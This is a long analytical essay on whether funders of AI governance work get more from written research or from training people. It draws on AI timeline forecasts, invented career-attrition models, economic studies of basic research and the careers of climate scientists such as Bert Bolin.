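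Institutions depend on people most heavily at the beginning. The British taskforce had a mandate and £100 million, but it still needed researchers. *UK Foundation Model Task Force Expression of Interest*, an online forum post, passed on Hogarth's appeal for AI specialists and safety researchers. He told TIME that a community of researchers had been waiting for such a chance, and that many took a real pay cut. Without the earlier programmes and research groups that built up that community, the taskforce would have taken longer to start. Once established, the taskforce could outlast its founders. It has survived a change of government and is now called the AI Security Institute.

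### When each is the better investment

Funding a written answer usually makes the most sense when the problem is well defined. Suppose a government requires companies to report their most powerful AI models and needs to define which models count. One specialist can write the definition, and officials can adopt it without meeting her. Nobody can yet write such an answer about rights for digital minds, because nobody knows what those minds will be like or who will have to decide. It makes more sense to pay several people to study that question for years.

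Written answers also last longer when the facts they describe are stable. In 2021 Dafoe himself co-wrote a history of Baruch's plan for nuclear weapons. That history will be about as accurate in 2040 as it is today, unless new archives open. But a report on whether current AI models could help someone make a biological weapon may be wrong within months. A government that wants a reliable answer every year needs an institution that keeps hiring people to test new models.

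The number of decision-makers matters too. During the pandemic, FHI's researchers produced tailored analysis for officials in several governments. According to Sandberg, the same project reached 10,000 users a day. An official with a single decision to make can tell an expert what she needs to know and question the answer. No group of experts could do that for 10,000 people a day, but a website can give them all the same forecast.

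These conditions can conflict. In 2014 the control of superintelligence was an open problem and the facts were changing, which should have favoured training people over writing a book. But Bostrom had many possible readers, and he could influence them by showing that the problem was serious, without solving it.

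## The case that there is too little time for careers to pay off

Altman could act on *Superintelligence* soon after reading it because he was already running Y Combinator. A student who starts studying AI governance in 2027 might need ten or fifteen years to reach a post with that much influence. If the most important decisions about AI come in 2030, she will still be junior. AI systems may also know more about the subject than she does by then, which would give her superiors little reason to ask for her opinion.

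The objection depends on whether the time between a person's first training and first post with real influence is longer than the time left.

### When advanced AI might arrive

Forecasters disagree partly because they are forecasting different events. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) give the latest forecast from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the well-known scenario *AI 2027*. Their main milestone is a Superhuman AI Researcher, an AI that would let a company do better with no human researchers than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also forecast AI that could automate all white-collar work, and *Quickly, There's No Time*, a commentary on the update, quotes their odds.

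Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, has one question about "weakly general AI" and a more demanding one about the first general AI system. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts as well as superforecasters, who have unusually good records of predicting world events. It defines AGI strictly, as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord forecasts transformative AI, by which he loosely means AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind gave a date for AGI, reported in Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*.

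| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Probably 2027 |
| The same group | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
| Hassabis, 2026 | AGI | 2028 or 2029 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 |
| Ord, March 2026 | Transformative AI | Median 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away |
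| Forecasting Research Institute, April–May 2026 | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | Median 2050 for experts, 2047 for superforecasters |

The earliest dates come with a condition. Lifland and colleagues assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much.

Forecasters who expected faster AI progress have recently been more accurate. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared predictions with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters underestimated it most, AI experts also underestimated it, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. This is a reason to expect AGI before 2050, but errors in predicting 18 months of progress do not show how long before 2050 it will arrive.

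There is also evidence for slower progress. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that AI can complete only much shorter tasks in real work than benchmark results suggest. Many benchmarks use tasks that a computer can mark right or wrong, and these tend to be tidier than ordinary work. From June to October 2026, the length of the tasks that OpenAI's systems completed 80 per cent of the time grew far more slowly than the *AI 2027* scenario predicted.

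Forecasts of fast AI progress are also unstable. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project reported that its dates had hardly changed. By November, Lifland had moved his median for the Superhuman AI Researcher from about 2030 to 2027. A funder who approved a two-year fellowship in August because of the 2030 estimate would have regretted it within three months, and another revision could make the fellowship look sensible again.

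### How much AI research AI already does

Laboratories' own figures are one reason for the early dates. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its Claude models had led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervised the work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate it.

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* summarises an 11-week investigation by METR, an outside nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and it attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Staff who used Anthropic's best internal model said AI made them about 12 times as productive.

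Those two numbers are hard to reconcile. If researchers did 12 times as much and progress depended only on their work, one would expect progress to have more than doubled in speed. The larger figure concerns a new model, so its full effect may not have appeared yet. But staff may overestimate how much they get done, or spend much of their time waiting for computing power. Outsiders cannot settle this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions but conceded that they make the work harder to check. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research but it was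 hard to say exactly how much.

If the acceleration of AI research compounds, even 2030 may be too late a date to plan for. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, found that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. She works at METR but had no part in the investigation. Few career plans could pay off in a year, even for an established expert who only had to change subject.

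### How many trained people would be in place

Suppose 100 people start training in January 2027 and 8 per cent of those remaining leave the field each year. After *t* years, 100 × 0.92<sup>*t*</sup> people remain, so 66 would still be in the field if the AI transition arrived in January 2032, and 29 if it arrived in January 2042.

The people who stay also become more senior. Suppose nobody holds an influential post for the first three years, and the share of remaining people who hold one then rises by five percentage points a year until it reaches 60 per cent. These figures are invented and probably generous. An influential post here means any post in which someone makes or shapes decisions about AI. Such a post is much easier to get than the right post at the time of a particular decision.

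| January of | People remaining | Share of them in influential posts | People in influential posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 78 | 0% | 0 |
| 2032 | 66 | 10% | 7 |
| 2037 | 43 | 35% | 15 |
| 2040 | 34 | 50% | 17 |
| 2042 | 29 | 60% | 17 |
| 2047 | 19 | 60% | 11 |

On these assumptions, more than half of the original 100 trainees have left the field by the ninth year. It takes until after January 2040 for most of the people still in the field to hold influential posts. Even then, only 17 of the original 100 hold such posts, and the number hardly rises afterwards because departures cancel out promotions.

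The result depends heavily on how fast people rise. On a faster path, the first people get influential posts after one year, and the share in such posts then grows by ten percentage points a year. On a slower path, the first people wait five years, and the share then grows by 2.5 points a year. The last three columns below show how many of the original 100 people hold influential posts on the date when half of those remaining do.

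| Career path | Half hold influential posts by January of | 4% leave each year | 8% leave | 15% leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 2033 | 39 | 30 | 19 |
| Middle | 2040 | 29 | 17 | 6 |
| Slow | 2052 | 18 | 6 | 1 |

If senior and junior people leave at the same rate, attrition reduces the number of people but does not change the date. If juniors leave more often, the date moves earlier, because fewer people without influential posts remain to be counted. The programme would then look faster even though it had not placed any more people.

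If the decisions come in 2027, everyone on the middle path is still in their first year. In October 2032, the date Metaculus forecasts for a general AI system, eight or nine of the 100 are in influential posts. In 2038, Ord's median date, the number rises to 16. By 2050 it is back to about nine, because 85 have left.

People who start training in 2027 could also be too early. If AGI arrives in 2050, people who start in 2035 could be well placed, and the main reason to train anyone in 2027 would be that they could teach later groups. The case for training beginners now as future decision-makers is strongest if AGI arrives in the late 2030s or early 2040s.

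### Beginners and AI that can do their work

The model leaves out the possibility that AI will make the trainees' knowledge obsolete. In a 2026 online debate about funding AI safety training, one participant guessed that perhaps half of the people who started serious work on AI safety in the next year would never become as good at research as the best AI systems. He expected AI to match top human experts by 2028, and said that if he worked on training, he would already give less priority to its earliest stages.

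Another participant replied that such people have very little of their impact through research. He thought most of it comes from helping others understand AI and what is at stake, and some from building tools that help companies or countries coordinate. He also doubted that people need five years of research experience to be useful, since AI models can fill gaps in what they know.

The first participant conceded that his argument applies much less to policy and communications work, which is what most people trained in AI governance would do, but he defended it well for research careers. Beginners learn by helping experienced researchers, who take them on partly because the help is useful. If an AI system does a beginner's tasks better, a mentor gains less by accepting her, and she may never get the experience or contacts she would need for a senior post. AI could therefore make new researchers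 take longer to establish themselves while making established ones more productive.

Whether something similar happens in government depends on what junior staff do. An assistant who mainly summarises reports is easy to replace. It is harder to replace one who knows which official will object to a proposal and whom that official trusts, but assistants learn this partly by doing the routine work that AI may take over.

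### Recruiting people who are already senior

The most direct reply to the timing objection is to train people who are already senior. Many of the people in charge in 2030 may already be in office or close to it, and a deputy minister who learns about AI in 2027 can use that knowledge within months. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests a version of this idea, in which governments could start training officials now so that they are used to AI advice when it matters.

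Suppose the same money could either train 100 beginners or teach ten people who already hold influential posts, and that 8 per cent of each group leave each year. In 2030, about eight of the ten would still be in influential posts, but none of the beginners on the middle path would have reached one. By 2040, about three of the ten and 17 of the beginners would be in such posts. If AI were certain to arrive in one of those two years, training the beginners would put more informed people in place on average unless the chance of 2030 exceeded about 63 per cent. If an informed person were worth twice as much in 2030, because fewer others would know the subject, the threshold would fall to about 46 per cent.

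A funder who gives even odds to the two dates could therefore reasonably choose either group. The result also depends on how much the established people learn. If half of them attend a two-day course and carry on as before, only about four well-informed people would be in place in 2030. Still, this reply is the strongest one if the timeline is three years, because it doesn't require anyone to be promoted.

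### Choosing posts with short lead times

Beginners could instead aim for posts they can reach quickly, such as adviser to a legislator or analyst at a new institute. On the fast path in the model, 16 of the 100 hold influential posts by January 2030, compared with none on the middle path. People who run or fund training programmes also report that newcomers, including some university students, often do useful work within a year. That is encouraging, although doing useful work is much easier than reaching an influential post.

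This reply still partly holds on a three-year timeline, but the people placed in that time will know less. In an August 2026 interview, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord gives an example of what long experience can produce. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted to reduce their fleets of nuclear-capable bombers, but each needed to see that the other had done so. Somebody eventually proposed sawing the aircraft in half, so that the other side's spy planes could see the pieces. Ord thinks people have ideas like this only after thinking about a problem for quite a long time. An adviser with 18 months' experience would be less likely to think of it, though she might recognise a good idea when an older colleague or an AI system suggested it.

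Some influence may also be temporary. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that machine-learning researchers have power over AI companies because they can choose where to work, but expect the researchers to lose most of that power once AI automates their research. A beginner who could become a machine-learning researcher by 2028 might have more influence in her second year than in her tenth.

### Planning for a wide range of dates

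Ord replies that nobody should plan around a single date. Well-informed people disagree too much for anyone to be confident in a narrow range, and many of them are individually very uncertain. Daniel Kokotajlo, another author of the AI Futures Project's forecasts, is one of the best-known believers in early arrival. When Ord wrote, Kokotajlo's median for AI at least as good as top human experts at nearly all intellectual tasks was 2030, but he also thought there was a 10 per cent chance that it was more than 25 years away.

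Ord names training students in AI safety or governance, and rising through government, among the slow projects that still deserve support. He used to think it was too late to write another book, since a book takes about five years to plan, publish and have an effect. He now gives transformative AI about a one-in-five chance of arriving within that time, so the book keeps 80 per cent of the value it would otherwise have. He guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it would still be their best about half the time after allowing for AI timelines, because people's best option is often several times better than their second best.

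On the middle path, half of the remaining people would not be in influential posts until 2040, and Ord forecasts a slightly better than even chance that transformative AI arrives before then. Some trainees would have useful posts sooner, so these careers lose less than half their expected value, but still well above the 20 per cent he allows for a book. His forecast dates from March 2026, eight months before METR's report. Anyone who now thinks transformative AI is likely by 2030 would have to discount long careers far more.

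On the forum page *broad timelines*, a commenter on Ord's essay argued that most people should concentrate on early dates even if they accept his uncertainty. The commenter gave full automation of AI research about a 25 per cent chance within two and a half years and 50 per cent within five. The commenter reasoned that if AI arrives soon, the danger is greater and fewer people are working on it, so each can do more good. It is also easier to plan for a world that resembles today's. Finally, the commenter thought that work designed for an early date usually remains useful if AI comes later, but that the reverse is less true.

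A deputy minister who learns about AI in 2027 may still find the knowledge useful in 2035, but many of the ministers in office by then will be people nobody would have picked for training in 2027. Ord points out that by 2035 there could be different leading AI companies, a different balance between the United States and China, and much stronger public feeling about AI. A programme that teaches students which officials and companies matter today would leave them poorly prepared for such changes. Teaching them how treaties work, or how to judge technical claims, would be more useful later on and not much less useful early on.

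Planning for a wide range of dates doesn't help this year's beginners if AI arrives in three years. It does give funders a reason to keep paying for some slow training while the date is uncertain, and Ord himself accepts that the world as a whole prepares too little for an early arrival. *Quickly, There's No Time* puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below half and similarly concludes that a plan is bad if it needs more time than a 2027 arrival would allow, or if it has no fallback should AI take longer.

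MacAskill and Moorhouse add that much of the preparation for an intelligence explosion would waste little if the explosion never came. They compare it to home insurance, which nobody can buy once the house is on fire. This is a good answer to people who think AGI is far off or impossible, but it doesn't help with a three-year timeline, where the worry is that people who start training today won't be ready until after the explosion. Some trainees may also sacrifice several years of another career.

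A deliberate slowdown would help more. If governments or companies delayed the decisive year from 2030 to 2032, the number of trainees in influential posts would rise from none to seven on the middle path and from 16 to 26 on the fast one. But almost everyone who would have to agree to the delay would have been in their post since before the training began.

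## What studies of basic research say about trained people

Governments pay for basic science partly because it trains people, and Dafoe uses this to argue that research on AI governance can be worthwhile even if few of its papers matter. Economists have tried for decades to find out how basic research benefits the economy. The comparison helps Dafoe's case only if trained people are a major part of that benefit. Even then it may fail, because a chemist looking for work has hundreds of possible employers, while an expert on AI treaties has a handful.

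### Seven routes from research to the economy

Martin and Tang (2007), in *The benefits from publicly funded research*, argue that engineers rely on know-how that nobody has written down as well as on published discoveries. This is partly why they call it seriously misleading to think that scientists publish a discovery, engineers turn it into a technology and a company sells the result, so that the paper is what the public pays for. Marginal Revolution's *Is Science a Public Good?* (2024) illustrates the role of know-how with the chef Thomas Keller, who published the recipes from his restaurant, the French Laundry, without putting it out of business.

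Salter and Martin (2001), in *The economic benefits of publicly funded basic research*, reviewed statistical studies, surveys and case studies and listed six channels through which research produces economic benefits. Martin and Tang later added social knowledge, an understanding of how people and regulators respond to a technology. The last column of the table below shows what each channel might look like in research on post-AGI challenges.

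| Channel | Example from industry | Possible counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Useful knowledge | A company bases a drug on a published finding | A negotiator uses a report on space law |
| Skilled people | A company hires a new PhD | A ministry hires someone who has studied digital minds |
| Instruments and methods | Chipmakers adopt a laboratory technique | A regulator adopts a test for dangerous AI |
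| Networks | An engineer phones an academic she met at a conference | An official does the same |
| Problem-solving capacity | Graduates fix a fault nobody has seen before | An adviser responds to a crisis nobody planned for |
| New firms | Biologists found a biotechnology company | Researchers found a company that audits AI developers |
| Social knowledge | A seed company learns why people oppose genetically modified food | A government learns how voters would react to rights for AI |

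Skilled people are only one of the seven entries on the list, but networks and problem-solving capacity also consist of people, and new firms need founders. Trained people can therefore look like a seventh of the benefit or most of it, depending on how one draws up the list. Social knowledge is the entry most like AI governance research, and Martin and Tang found few empirical studies of it.

### Do trained people come first?

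Many of the studies that Martin and Tang reviewed suggest that hiring skilled graduates is the most important way companies benefit from basic research. Martin and Tang agree that much evidence supports this, but they say nobody can rigorously rank the ways companies benefit, because some are so hard to measure. Companies that fund university research do not try to calculate their own return, because they think doing so would be too complex and costly.

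Papers also rank first in some surveys. In one that Martin and Tang cite, large European companies relied heavily on scientific publications to learn about public research. *From Public Labs to Private Firms* (Bergeaud, Guillouzouic and colleagues, 2022) describes another, by Cohen, Nelson and Walsh, in which papers, conferences and personal exchanges mattered most.

These answers conflict less than they seem to, because a manager who learns from papers employs people who can understand them. Economists call a company's ability to recognise and use what others have discovered its absorptive capacity, and a company usually has to do some research of its own to develop it. A survey that asks managers to rank papers and people therefore cannot separate the contribution of one from that of the other.

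In *The Effect of Public Science on Corporate R&D*, Arora, Belenzon and colleagues (2023) tried to separate the two statistically, using data on American public companies from 1980 to 2015. A simple comparison would mislead, because an exciting new technology can attract both PhD students and company money. They therefore looked at changes in federal research budgets that they could predict from the political make-up of the congressional subcommittees overseeing those budgets. Such changes affect how many scientists universities train, but should have little to do with which technologies are promising.

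When the number of PhD dissertations close to a company's technology rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a quantity varies), the company's patents rose by about 53 per cent and its own scientific publications by about 22 per cent. A rise in relevant university papers had little effect. A rise in university patents led to fewer company patents, probably because start-ups used the university patents to compete.

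This is the best evidence that people matter more than papers, at least for large companies. But *The Effect of University Science on Corporate Innovation*, the version that *Management Science* accepted, reports a more limited result for papers. Companies respond little to them on average in the short run, but more in the life sciences and when the company is close to the frontier of its technology. A short-run test would hardly detect the effect of a paper that becomes useful after twenty years. Some of the apparent effect of people could also come from what they wrote in their dissertations, although few companies are likely to read many of them.

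People play a smaller role in the French evidence. Bergeaud and colleagues (2025) studied a programme that awarded €1.5 billion to 170 groups of laboratories. They estimate that each euro led nearby companies to spend another €0.81 on research and development. To find out how, they read the groups' reports to the funding agency. Contracts with companies appeared in 75 per cent of the reports, the movement of people into companies or start-ups in 52 per cent, and informal contacts in 30 per cent.

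The groups wrote those reports in 2012, when they had barely begun, so the percentages describe plans. Later data showed that both contracts and moves increased, and Bergeaud and colleagues give contracts the central role. Some contracts were for a company and a laboratory to supervise a PhD student together, which is a form of training. In others, a company bought research from people who stayed at their university. A government could buy advice on AI in the same way, without giving the adviser a government post.

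So the literature puts trained people at or near the top for companies, without proving that they come first.

### Following the people

In *Wrapping It Up in a Person*, Zolas and colleagues (2015) used census data to trace the jobs and earnings, from 2010 to 2012, of 3,197 people whom research grants had supported during their PhDs at eight American universities. About 40 per cent had gone to private companies and the rest to universities or government. According to Pacific Standard's *A Better Measure of the Return on Investment*, the companies that hired them had a median payroll of $90,000 per worker, compared with $33,000 for companies in general.

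That shows where the scientists went, but not what effect they had on their employers. Companies that pay well can afford to hire PhDs, and may have been more productive before they hired any. Julia Lane, who helped lead the study, said it was not designed to show that the funding caused the scientists' success, and that they might have done as well without it.

Wages measure a scientist's value less well in government than in companies. In *Measuring the Return on Investment in Research in Universities*, Holbrook, Wixted and colleagues wanted to use the extra starting salary of graduates with research experience to measure what the research had added. That makes some sense where companies compete for staff, but a government adviser earns the same for persuading a minister to sign a disastrous treaty as for persuading her to reject it.

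In *Evaluating the social economic benefits of publicly funded basic research* (2002), Christian Zellner distinguished two things scientists take with them when they leave research: the facts and theories it produces, and the general problem-solving methods they learn by doing it. In *The Economic Effects of Basic Research*, he tested his ideas on scientists who had worked for the Max Planck Society, a large German organisation for basic research. According to Martin and Tang's summary, those who moved to industry mainly used the knowledge behind their problem-solving strategies and made less use of the latest theories.

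This is encouraging for anyone who trains people for problems that nobody can yet describe. But companies had hired these scientists, often to solve technical problems, so they were the people whose methods were most likely to be useful. A physicist in an industrial laboratory can run another experiment when the first one fails, whereas an official negotiating over AI may get only one attempt, so a method that depends on repeated trials will not help her much.

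Knowledge Transfer Partnerships, a British scheme that began in 1975 under another name, comes closer to the fellowships that place AI experts in government. It places an "associate" in a company to work on a project with a university. In *Enhancing Impact*, Hughes and Martin (2012) count the movement of people among the most important ways research has an effect, and they report a 2002 evaluation of the scheme. Companies offered 62 per cent of the associates a permanent job, and 84 per cent of those accepted, so about half of all associates stayed.

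In the same evaluation, about two-thirds of the companies thought that their project had fully or almost fully met its technical aims, but only about 40 per cent said that it had also met its commercial aims. Advisers may similarly give good advice that doesn't improve the result, and a ministry has no sales figures with which to measure how often this happens.

### What a late grant does to trainees

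The strongest recent evidence on research funding and careers concerns people who leave. In *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (2024), Tham, Staudt and colleagues studied only renewed grants of one type, the main research grant of the US National Institutes of Health, which lasts four or five years. More than a fifth of the renewals came over 30 days late, and the study compared the laboratories that had to wait with similar ones that did not. Since all of them eventually got their money, the delay is a more likely cause of any later difference than the quality of their science.

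In laboratories with only one such grant, a delay made graduate students and postdoctoral researchers 6.1 percentage points more likely to stop working in the United States, an increase of about 60 per cent. About 70 per cent of the extra leavers seem to have gone abroad, and almost all published less than before. Professors kept their jobs. In laboratories with several grants, a delay had no measurable effect on anyone's employment. Delays of more than 90 days did no more harm than shorter ones, which suggests that laboratories struggled to cover even a brief gap.

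A funder who judged these laboratories by whether the professor was still publishing would miss most of the damage. If trained people are the main output, it is worth paying to make funding reliable. A reserve covering three months of salaries may save more careers than another round of fellowships. This finding probably also applies to research on post-AGI challenges, where many junior researchers depend on one short grant and their employer depends on one or two donors.

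It is harder to say how many of them a gap would drive out. Most of the researchers who left FHI stayed in the field, but they were well known and other organisations wanted them. A newcomer halfway through her first fellowship has fewer options.

### Departments that lost scientists and departments that lost buildings

If people are the lasting result of research, losing them should do lasting damage. Fabian Waldinger tested this using the history of German science. From 1933 the Nazi government dismissed scientists from the universities, most of them because they were Jewish, and Allied bombs later destroyed university buildings. Some departments lost many scientists and others few or none, and the bomb damage was similarly uneven.

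Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, brains, and science*, found that when a department lost 10 per cent of its scientific talent, its output fell by 0.2 standard deviations in the short run. Losing 10 per cent of its physical facilities to bombing reduced output by only 0.05 standard deviations. Departments recovered from the bombing, but the loss of scientists still reduced their output in the long run. Output fell most when departments lost their most distinguished scientists.

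Waldinger compared people with buildings, whereas Dafoe's argument is about people and papers. The dismissals are also relevant to Dafoe's argument, because the scientists who remained could still read what their former colleagues had published, and this was evidently not enough to keep their departments productive.

However, the results do not show that individuals are the durable asset. A professor whom the government dismissed at 45 in 1933 would have retired by about 1960, so the longer the damage lasted, the more of it must have come from the students he did not train and the colleagues he did not attract. The departments lost a group that could replace its own members, which is closer to an institution than to a collection of careers.

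The loss to science as a whole was also smaller than the loss to Germany, since many of the dismissed scientists continued their work abroad. And a funder cannot use Waldinger's figures alone to choose between paying for scientists and paying for buildings, because replacing a tenth of a department's scientists may cost far more, or far less, than replacing a tenth of its buildings.

Some equipment is as hard to replace as people. In *What Do Lab Disasters Tell Us about the Importance of Physical Capital* (Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition, 2021), Stefano Baruffaldi and Fabian Gaessler studied scientists whose laboratories had suffered fires, floods or explosions. Scientists who lost only standard equipment recovered quickly, but those who lost equipment or materials they had built up over years for a particular purpose produced less for a long time.

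Both studies suggest that the lasting assets, whether people or things, are those that take years to build. Research on post-AGI challenges needs few laboratories, but it can produce such assets too, for example a long record of how AI systems behaved in the same tests. If a group maintains the record well, the record might last after everyone who started it has left.

Baruffaldi and Gaessler also found that scientists in older laboratories, who had probably lost more obsolete equipment, were more likely to change the direction of their research, and their output recovered. The equipment they had accumulated seems to have kept them on their old path. A career built on one view of AI can similarly make it harder for a researcher to change direction.

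### How far the comparison holds

The economic case for training scientists depends on training many of them. Suppose, using the invented figure from earlier, that each trained person has an independent 5 per cent chance of reaching a relevant post. If a country trains 3,000 people, about 150 will reach one, and the total will almost certainly fall between 120 and 180. A programme that trains 30 people can expect one or two to do so, and there is a 21 per cent chance that none will. A good average return in science is therefore a poor guide to what one small programme will achieve, even if each person's odds are the same.

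A bigger difference is whether the number of jobs can grow. Arora and colleagues' explanation is that more PhDs make research cheaper, so companies do more of it. A company that can hire good chemists for less may open a second laboratory, but a president has only one national security adviser, however many good candidates there are. The 53 per cent rise in patents is therefore no guide to what extra candidates would add for a post like that. It is a better guide for organisations that can expand, such as AI companies and government institutes that test AI models.

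Basic science also has a safeguard that policy lacks. If a scientist gives a company a bad idea, the product usually fails in a test or in the market, and the company stops making it, but officials may follow bad advice for years without finding out. Hughes and Martin point out that when research affects society through policy, the benefit may be negligible or negative, depending on whether the policy works. None of the studies of patents and wages can show how often this happens.

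Research can also take a long time to have an effect. Hughes and Martin cite an estimate that British research on heart disease took between 10 and 25 years to improve patients' health. A better drug is still useful if it comes five years late, but advice about an intelligence explosion may no longer be useful by then. Trained people may still spread research faster than the other channels do, since graduates bring recent knowledge to work on their first day, but the studies of companies do not show how soon anyone in government will listen to them.

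Other findings apply better to AI governance. Waldinger's evidence that a few exceptional people account for much of the loss is worrying for a field with only dozens of researchers, where losing three or four could leave nobody to supervise the juniors. German scientists of the 1930s also needed much less equipment than physicists do now, so in that respect his case fits AI governance better than it fits modern physics.

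The finding about absorptive capacity probably carries over best from companies to government offices. An office where nobody understands AI will struggle to use even an excellent report, just as a company without researchers struggles to use a scientific paper. One knowledgeable official can tell her colleagues which report to trust and whom to call with other questions. A second or third such official in the same office adds less, because the office can already do most of this. If the comparison with companies holds here, ten trained people would usually do more good in ten different offices than in one, provided each has enough standing for colleagues to consult them.

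## How early climate scientists came to policy roles

Climate scientists studied global warming for decades before governments had to decide anything about it, and enough time has passed to see what became of those scientists. In 1979 the White House asked the US National Academy of Sciences how far it could trust forecasts that carbon dioxide from fossil fuels would warm the planet. The academy recruited nine scientists under the meteorologist Jule Charney, and they met for five days that July at Woods Hole, Massachusetts. Their report, *Carbon Dioxide and Climate*, estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the Earth by about 3°C, give or take 1.5°C. The best estimate was still 3°C more than forty years later.

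The nine therefore understood the problem early and well. The academy also chose them before anyone could know who would rise, so counting their careers does not bias the sample toward people who succeeded.

### What became of the nine

A major policy post here means the leadership of a government agency, or of an official body that advises governments on climate.

| Member | Employer in 1979 | Later career | Years from report to major policy post |
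|---|---|---|---|
| Jule Charney | MIT | Died in 1981 | None |
| Akio Arakawa | University of California, Los Angeles | Remained a professor there | None |
| D. James Baker | University of Washington | Headed the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), 1993–2001 | 14 |
| Bert Bolin | University of Stockholm | First chair of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), 1988–1997 | 9 |
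| Robert Dickinson | National Center for Atmospheric Research | Research and university posts until he retired in 2018 | None |
| Richard Goody | Harvard | Remained a professor there | None |
| Cecil Leith | National Center for Atmospheric Research | Moved to another research laboratory | None |
| Henry Stommel | Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution | Remained there until he died in 1992 | None |
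| Carl Wunsch | MIT | Remained a professor there | None |

Two of the nine, or 22 per cent, reached such a post. Nine people are too few to give a precise rate. If they were a random sample, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 3 to 60 per cent.

Bolin held less senior policy posts earlier. He joined the Swedish government's scientific advisory board in 1983 and became the prime minister's scientific adviser in 1986, according to a tribute by Pachauri, who later chaired the IPCC himself. But both Bolin and Baker were already experienced scientists in 1979. Bolin had finished his doctorate in 1956 and Baker in 1962, so each took more than thirty years to get from a doctorate to a major policy post. In the middle scenario of the invented model described earlier, half of the people still in the field held influential posts after 13 years. That looks optimistic compared with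 these two careers, although the model counted much less senior posts.

The panel was not typical of the field either. The academy wanted distinguished scientists, who were probably more likely than their colleagues to get senior posts. But Verner Suomi, who chaired the academy's Climate Research Board, wrote in the foreword that the board had looked outside its own membership for unbiased views, which may have excluded the scientists closest to government.

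In his preface, Charney also thanked ten other scientists for unpublished results or helpful discussions. None of them seems to have taken a post of the kind Bolin and Baker held, so adding them to the count gives two out of 19, or about 11 per cent. But the ten include James Hansen, who became the most famous scientific witness on global warming, and Richard Lindzen, who became one of the best-known scientific critics of alarm about it. A count of posts misses both men's influence, and a funder who had trained both would have paid for influence in opposite directions.

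### Bolin and the panel he chaired

Bolin's post did not exist in 1979, and he helped create it. He had experience with this kind of work. According to Stockholm University's *Bert Bolin*, he was the first chairman of an international committee on atmospheric science in 1964 and of a global research programme in 1967.

In 1985 Bert Bolin was a leading figure at a meeting of scientists in Villach, Austria, which concluded that warming in the next century could exceed any in human history. The Independent's *Bert Bolin* credits him with writing the meeting's 500-page report and persuading Mostafa Tolba, head of the United Nations Environment Programme, to adopt its conclusions.

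*Explaining the Evolution of the IPCC Structure and Process* (Agrawala, 1997) describes how the IPCC was created. Tolba wanted a climate treaty and wrote to George Shultz, the American secretary of state, to urge action. The Environmental Protection Agency and the State Department were sympathetic to a treaty. The Department of Energy objected that no government officials had prepared the Villach report, and the White House thought the evidence too weak to justify expensive policies. The agencies and the White House compromised on an assessment run by governments. Supporters of a treaty thought the assessment would make one more likely, and opponents thought it would buy time. Bolin's work therefore led to the IPCC partly because the Reagan administration needed something to offer instead of a treaty.

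N. Sundararaman, a much less famous scientist, shaped what the IPCC would study. He began his career on an American assessment of how high-flying aircraft affect the climate, which ran from 1971 to 1975 and covered the science, the effects and the economics together. By 1987 he was at the World Meteorological Organization, where he helped to draft the resolution that led to the IPCC. He argued that the IPCC should be equally comprehensive, and it was. His career is much like what advocates of training people hope for, because he learnt how to do an assessment in his first job and used the lesson more than a decade later, in a post that would have been hard to predict. But Agrawala found him by working backwards from the IPCC, so his case cannot show how often this happens.

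Bolin's career shows how much a scientist's influence can depend on the post he holds. In 1986 he joined the Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases, a panel of six eminent scientists. It did not have to report to governments, which knew little about its work, and Bolin later complained that it had "no money and no muscle". By 1988 he was chairing the IPCC, with much the same expertise but with governments taking part. Jean Ripert, who chaired the talks on the 1992 climate convention, told Agrawala that the IPCC had educated many officials and made them more willing to negotiate.

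As chair, Bolin pressed for scientists from developing countries to take part because he thought their governments would not trust assessments written without them. Another chair might have made this a lower priority, although those governments would probably have demanded a role for their scientists anyway.

Bolin's best-documented intervention came in Madrid in 1995, when delegates argued past midnight over whether to call human influence on the climate "appreciable". NCSE, an American organisation that defends science teaching, describes him moving quietly between the factions until the British delegate suggested a subtler word to him. He then proposed "discernible". According to the American Institute of Physics' *International Cooperation* (2026), the exhausted delegates applauded and the gavel fell before the Saudi delegate could object.

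A less trusted chair might not have won agreement on that sentence. But the evidence for it came from new model results that other scientists had finished just in time, and in 2001 the IPCC went further and attributed most of the recent warming to greenhouse gases. Bolin's skill in Madrid may therefore have brought an official finding forward by about six years, which is valuable but worth much less than the finding itself.

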